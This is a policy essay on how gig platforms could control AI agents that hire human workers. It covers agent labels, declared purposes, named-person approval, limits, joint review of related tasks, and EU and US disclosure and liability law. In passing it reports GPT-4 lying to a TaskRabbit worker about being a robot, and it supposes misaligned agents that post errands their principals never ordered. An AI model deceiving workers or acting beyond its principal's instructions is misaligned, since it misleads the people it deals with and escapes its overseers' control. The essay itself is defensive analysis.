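A useful label would show workers that software sent the task and whom the software acts for. The platform can itself mark any task that arrives through its API or MCP server as sent by software. It shouldn't leave this to the requester, since workers couldn't tell from the labels on RentAHuman in February which tasks software had sent. To show whom the software acts for, the platform can use whatever it has verified, as in "Sent by software for a shop in Oakland, owner's ID checked".

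The label "uses AI" would be too vague, because it could describe both a client who asked a chatbot to fix her spelling and an agent that came up with the errand on its own. The worker would learn much more from "written by AI, approved by a person" or "sent by AI without review", if the platform knows which one is true.

The label alone would not stop any of the five requesters who want a package from the post office, and it would appear on the harmless agent's task as well as both harmful agents' tasks. But it gives the worker a reason to ask questions, or to turn the job down if she doesn't want to work for software. The label fails when an agent operates a browser, and even honest principals may avoid it if it puts off good applicants.

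### A declared purpose and end client

The platform could also require requesters to state in a sentence what the result is for and, if they are buying for someone else, to name that customer. California has a similar rule for automated phone calls. According to the California State Assembly, a live person must first state the nature of the call and the name, address and phone number of any business the caller represents, then ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the recording.

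Such a rule would have helped the Wired reporter on RentAHuman. The reporter's flower delivery was marketing for an unnamed AI start-up, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka insanları kiralayıp çalıştırdı! İşçiler kabusu yaşadı*.

Requesters can lie about their purpose. The man collecting stolen goods would write that he works during post office hours, as the honest woman would. His statement probably wouldn't stop the first package, but it would give the platform something to compare with his later tasks and a clear reason to close his account if it proved false.

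The declaration is more promising against a misaligned agent, provided that the platform also shows it to the principal. If the agent writes "collecting stock for the shop", the platform can't tell whether that is true, but the shop owner can check it against what she ordered.

Some clients have good reasons for secrecy. A company looking for new premises may not want landlords to find out, and a woman moving out of a violent partner's home has a much stronger need for privacy. The platform could learn the client's name and purpose but show the worker only a category, such as "property research, client's name withheld". The worker would then at least know that the platform was withholding something. But this would also shield a facial recognition company that preferred workers not to know whose pictures they were labelling, and the platform would hold a record of its clients' confidential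 information.

### Approval by a named person

An approval rule would require a person named by the principal to confirm each task before it is posted. The platform should ask for this confirmation on its own page, after checking the person's identity again, because an approval sent through the agent's application is only as reliable as that application. Upwork already sends clients to its site to pay. Approval before posting would also stop an agent from extracting information from applicants before any payment is made.

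Requiring human approval is the rule most likely to stop a misaligned agent, because the person asked to approve the task, such as a shop owner, would know that she never ordered it. It won't stop a dishonest principal, who will approve his own plan, but his approval will make it harder for him to blame the software afterwards.

The platform can confirm that a requester logged in to approve a task, but not that she read it. If her agent posts 50 tasks a week, she will probably be approving them without reading within a few days. The best remedy is to ask for her approval less often. If only two of the 50 need it, she may well read both, especially if one is marked as going to a new address.

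The platform could also test whether the shop owner checks errands before approving them. Airport security software sometimes adds a fake weapon to X-ray images to see whether the screener notices it. Similarly, the platform could occasionally put an invented errand that she should reject in her queue, and pause her agent if she approved it. She would find this annoying, and the test would suit a company with a full-time approver better than a small shop.

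A new California law, SB 947, requires more from a human reviewer than a click. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or fire someone must have a human corroborate the result, using the underlying information or evidence such as personnel records. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate. A hiring platform could similarly ask the shop owner to match an errand to an order or an email. That would take her a minute or two each time, so it makes sense only for the riskier tasks.

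### Limits on new agents

Suppose a platform lets each new agent post three tasks a week and spend $100, until it has gone two months without a serious complaint. An agent ordering photographs of ten office entrances couldn't order the last one until the fourth week. By then its principal would probably have received a card statement. Software can enforce this limit without any information about the agent's purpose, though it has to add up the tasks and spending of all of a principal's agents.

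The limit wouldn't stop a single package errand, and an agent could get around it by waiting or by ordering logos to earn a higher limit. The platform should therefore keep separate limits for different kinds of work, so that a hundred trouble-free logo orders don't qualify an agent to send out parcels.

The limit would sometimes hold back honest newcomers. A charity that needs 30 people the day after a flood can't wait two months, so platform staff would need a way to lift the limit after talking to someone at the charity.

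### Reviewing related tasks together

JURIST gives an example of a plan that only reviewing its tasks together could reveal. One worker notes when someone leaves a building each morning, another photographs an address the same person visits in the afternoon, and a third records which car is parked outside a different address at night. Each request looks harmless on its own, but a reviewer who saw all three under one principal's name might recognise an attempt to learn a person's daily routine.

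A platform could group tasks by principal and look for shared places, people and dates. Staff couldn't check every combination by hand, since 40 tasks make 9,880 combinations of three. A language model can read all 40 tasks at once and pass the worrying combinations to staff.

Reviewing tasks in groups could catch an agent serving a dishonest principal, or a misaligned agent, without either admitting anything. It would miss a single package errand with no related tasks, and any plan spread over several platforms or over accounts in different names. It would also flag estate agents and process servers, whose jobs involve visiting addresses and noting who is there. Platforms could pool their records to find plans that span several of them, but each would then be showing its customers' orders to its competitors.

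### The worker's right to ask, refuse and report

A worker should be able to ask whether software posted a task, who the task is for and what its purpose is. If the task came through the platform's API or MCP server, the platform can answer the first question from its own records. That is safer than relying on the requester, since GPT-4 lied when a TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot. The person or organization behind the task would have to answer the other two questions before the worker started.

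A worker who didn't like the answers could refuse without losing her rating or her place in search results. If she discovered the problem only after arriving, she would be paid for the trip out of escrow. Refusing should also end the conversation, so that an agent can't keep sending messages, as the one behind the flower delivery did.

Any of the three harmful requesters might fail this test, because the worker may notice something that no filter can detect, such as an empty building at the delivery address. But she has to notice it and be able to afford to refuse. That 79 people applied for the passcode job on RentAHuman suggests that many workers wouldn't refuse. Paying for abandoned trips would also attract some false reports, so the platform would need proof that the worker had made the trip.

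### Three tasks and three levels of scrutiny

The rules are less burdensome if the platform matches them to the task. The table shows an example for three tasks posted by agents, with illustrative limits.

| Rule | Label 1,000 street photographs | Photograph a building's entrances | Deliver an unmarked parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose and end client | A category, unless the pictures show identifiable people | Full answer to the platform, at least a category to the worker | Full answer to both, plus the contents, sender and recipient |
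| Approval by a named person | Once, for the batch and its budget | For each building | For each parcel, after a fresh login |
| Limits on a new agent | On spending | Three buildings a week | No parcels until the principal has passed an ID check |
| Joint review | Random samples | With the principal's other tasks about places or people | With all the principal's other errands |
| Worker's rights | Ask, refuse, report | The same, plus pay for a wasted trip | The same, plus a look inside before accepting the parcel |

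The rules are lightest for labelling because the worker stays at a desk and a mistake usually harms nobody. Labelling that involves identifiable people is an exception because of cases like the Toloka task about a girls' dance class, where the customer made facial recognition software.

Photographing entrances is normally lawful and often useful, but if the purpose is bad, the harm falls on people in the building, who never agreed to be involved. If the agent ordering photographs of ten office entrances needed approval for each building, its principal would see exactly what it was ordering. A dishonest principal would approve all ten, so the joint review matters more in that case.

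The rules are strictest for the parcel because the worker could unknowingly be carrying drugs or stolen goods, and nobody can undo a delivery. Looking inside reduces that risk, though many people wouldn't recognise a stolen phone. An honest customer sending a birthday present may find this excessive, but she could use an ordinary courier instead.

Requesters will try to get their tasks into a less strict category, for example by describing a parcel delivery as "help with a house move". The platform should therefore choose the category itself and let workers ask for a stricter one once they learn more about the task.

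### What EU law requires now

The EU already requires part of the label. Article 50(1) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers are those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

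The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these obligations to agents that make bookings, negotiate or conclude contracts. Such an agent should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for, and should confirm that it is an AI whenever somebody asks. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant".

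The duty applies to two-way exchanges, so it should cover an agent that invites a freelancer and can answer her reply. It is less clear whether it covers a job post that nobody can reply to. The duty doesn't cover messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent herself, but it still applies if she merely could have reviewed them. A client who approves her agent's message without reading it hasn't properly reviewed it, though anyone else would find it hard to prove that she didn't read it.

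The exception for obvious cases is narrow because it applies only when there is almost no doubt. It probably doesn't apply on RentAHuman, where a worker may expect a task to come from an agent but people post tasks too.

A platform that only passes on what someone else's agent wrote doesn't become responsible under the Act. The Commission encourages the platform to preserve any labels but doesn't require it to show workers a label. A shop owner who uses a company's agent also has no duty under Article 50(1), though she might become a provider if she built her own.

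The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Conventus Law, commenting on the May draft, points out that the Act never uses the word "agent" and that the guidelines go further than its text. The duty to name the principal looks especially open to challenge, because Article 50(1) mentions only telling people they are dealing with AI.

### What US states require

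US AI disclosure laws mostly protect customers and give much less protection to workers whom an AI agent wants to hire. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares several of these laws. Maine's covers trade with consumers, New Jersey's covers the sale or advertising of merchandise and real estate, and one of Utah's requires a seller to disclose its use of AI when a consumer asks. The federal ban on deceptive commercial practices can also require disclosure if a consumer wouldn't expect the AI and it is likely to affect their choice.

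California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* comes closer. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and encourage a "purchase or sale of goods or services". Hiring a freelancer is arguably a purchase of services. But Luna offered real jobs while keeping quiet about being an AI, so it probably didn't deceive applicants about the content. The law also requires an intent to mislead, which the honest principal of a misaligned agent doesn't have.

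California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* also defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the actions are not the result of a person. An account that the shop owner shares with her agent might not count as a bot.

AB 410, a California bill, would have closed much of this gap. It would have required bots to identify themselves in their first message and answer questions about their identity truthfully, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. LegiScan's *CA AB410* shows that the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, but a Senate committee stopped it from advancing in August 2025.

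Some newer laws concern decisions about workers. Best Law Firms' *State AI Regulation Continues to Tighten in Utah, Iowa, Connecticut and Colorado* reports that Colorado has replaced its original AI Act with a narrower law on automated systems used in consequential decisions. In the EU, a July amendment postponed the AI Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The table is current as of 5 December 2026.

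| Rule | Status | Does it protect a worker whom an agent hires? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | In force | Yes, in two-way exchanges with the agent |
| California's bot law | In force | Only if the bot's user means to deceive her about the content |
| Maine, New Jersey and Utah disclosure laws | In force | Probably not, because they cover consumers or sales |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Unclear for a single errand |
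| California SB 947 | Enacted, applies from 1 July 2027 | No, it covers disciplining and firing employees |
| EU high-risk duties for employment AI | Enacted, apply from 2 December 2027 | Perhaps, if the system is meant for recruiting |
| California AB 410 | Never became law | It would have required the agent to identify itself |

The version of SB 947 that California's governor vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring and independent contractors.

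### Who is liable when an agent hires

A worker who doesn't get paid can't sue the agent. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract formed with the help of software can be valid if the software's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. That person will usually be the shop owner who connected the agent and gave it her card. Attribution is less certain if the agent exceeded its instructions, and a signed grant would help to show the limits of those instructions.

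Criminal liability depends much more on what each person knew. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines it mainly under English law, which treats someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime as having committed it himself. In one old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder, but not her. By the same reasoning, the man collecting stolen goods is guilty whether he hires the courier himself or has an agent do it, and the courier is innocent if she knew nothing about the crime.

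If the agent was misaligned, there may be nobody to convict, because the shop owner didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, the law doesn't treat the agent as capable of intent, and the courier may not have known they were helping commit one.

Krook concludes that liability is clear in only one of 20 outcomes, depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and is absent in nine. These counts make the liability gap look larger than it is, because each of the five scenarios is counted four times, once for each party, rather than once per crime. Five of the nine outcomes without liability are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario.

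Platform rules would change what people can prove. If the shop owner approved an errand by name, she would find it harder to deny knowing about it. A declared purpose would help the courier show what the requester had told her. But a label or warning could also count against the courier, because a court may treat deliberately not asking questions as knowledge.

Krook proposes strict liability, which needs no proof of intent, for users and workers when the risk is common knowledge. This is reasonable for users, who choose the agent and can switch it off. It seems harsh on a courier earning $25, who usually knows less than anyone else involved. Krook also warns that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, and the police may look for a way to hold her responsible. This is a good reason for platforms to require a named principal before a worker picks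 up a parcel.

### Small requesters and lax competitors

Reviewing a job costs about the same whatever the job is worth. At $30 an hour, five minutes of staff time costs $2.50, which is 10 percent of a $25 errand but only 0.05 percent of a $5,000 project. Large companies can also pay someone to handle approvals, while a small shop owner has to handle them between customers. A platform could spread the cost over all its fees, and lighter rules for harmless tasks would spare most small requesters. Even so, someone sending a legitimate parcel would wait longer than before.

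A strict platform may also lose business to a lax one. Mona chose an electricity supplier because it didn't ask for BankID, and an agent comparing hiring platforms could easily choose the same way. Mehta and Deshkumar, drawing on earlier research into gig work, argue that platforms don't correct such gaps on their own.

Some rules would apply to an agent whichever platform it used. Article 50(1) is one, because it applies to the agent's provider. A payment company's rules could have a similar effect. If Stripe required a named person's approval for parcel deliveries, both Taskrabbit and RentAHuman would have to comply or find another payment company. Stripe might then lose customers to a less strict rival, but platforms have far fewer payment companies to choose from than agents have places to post a task.
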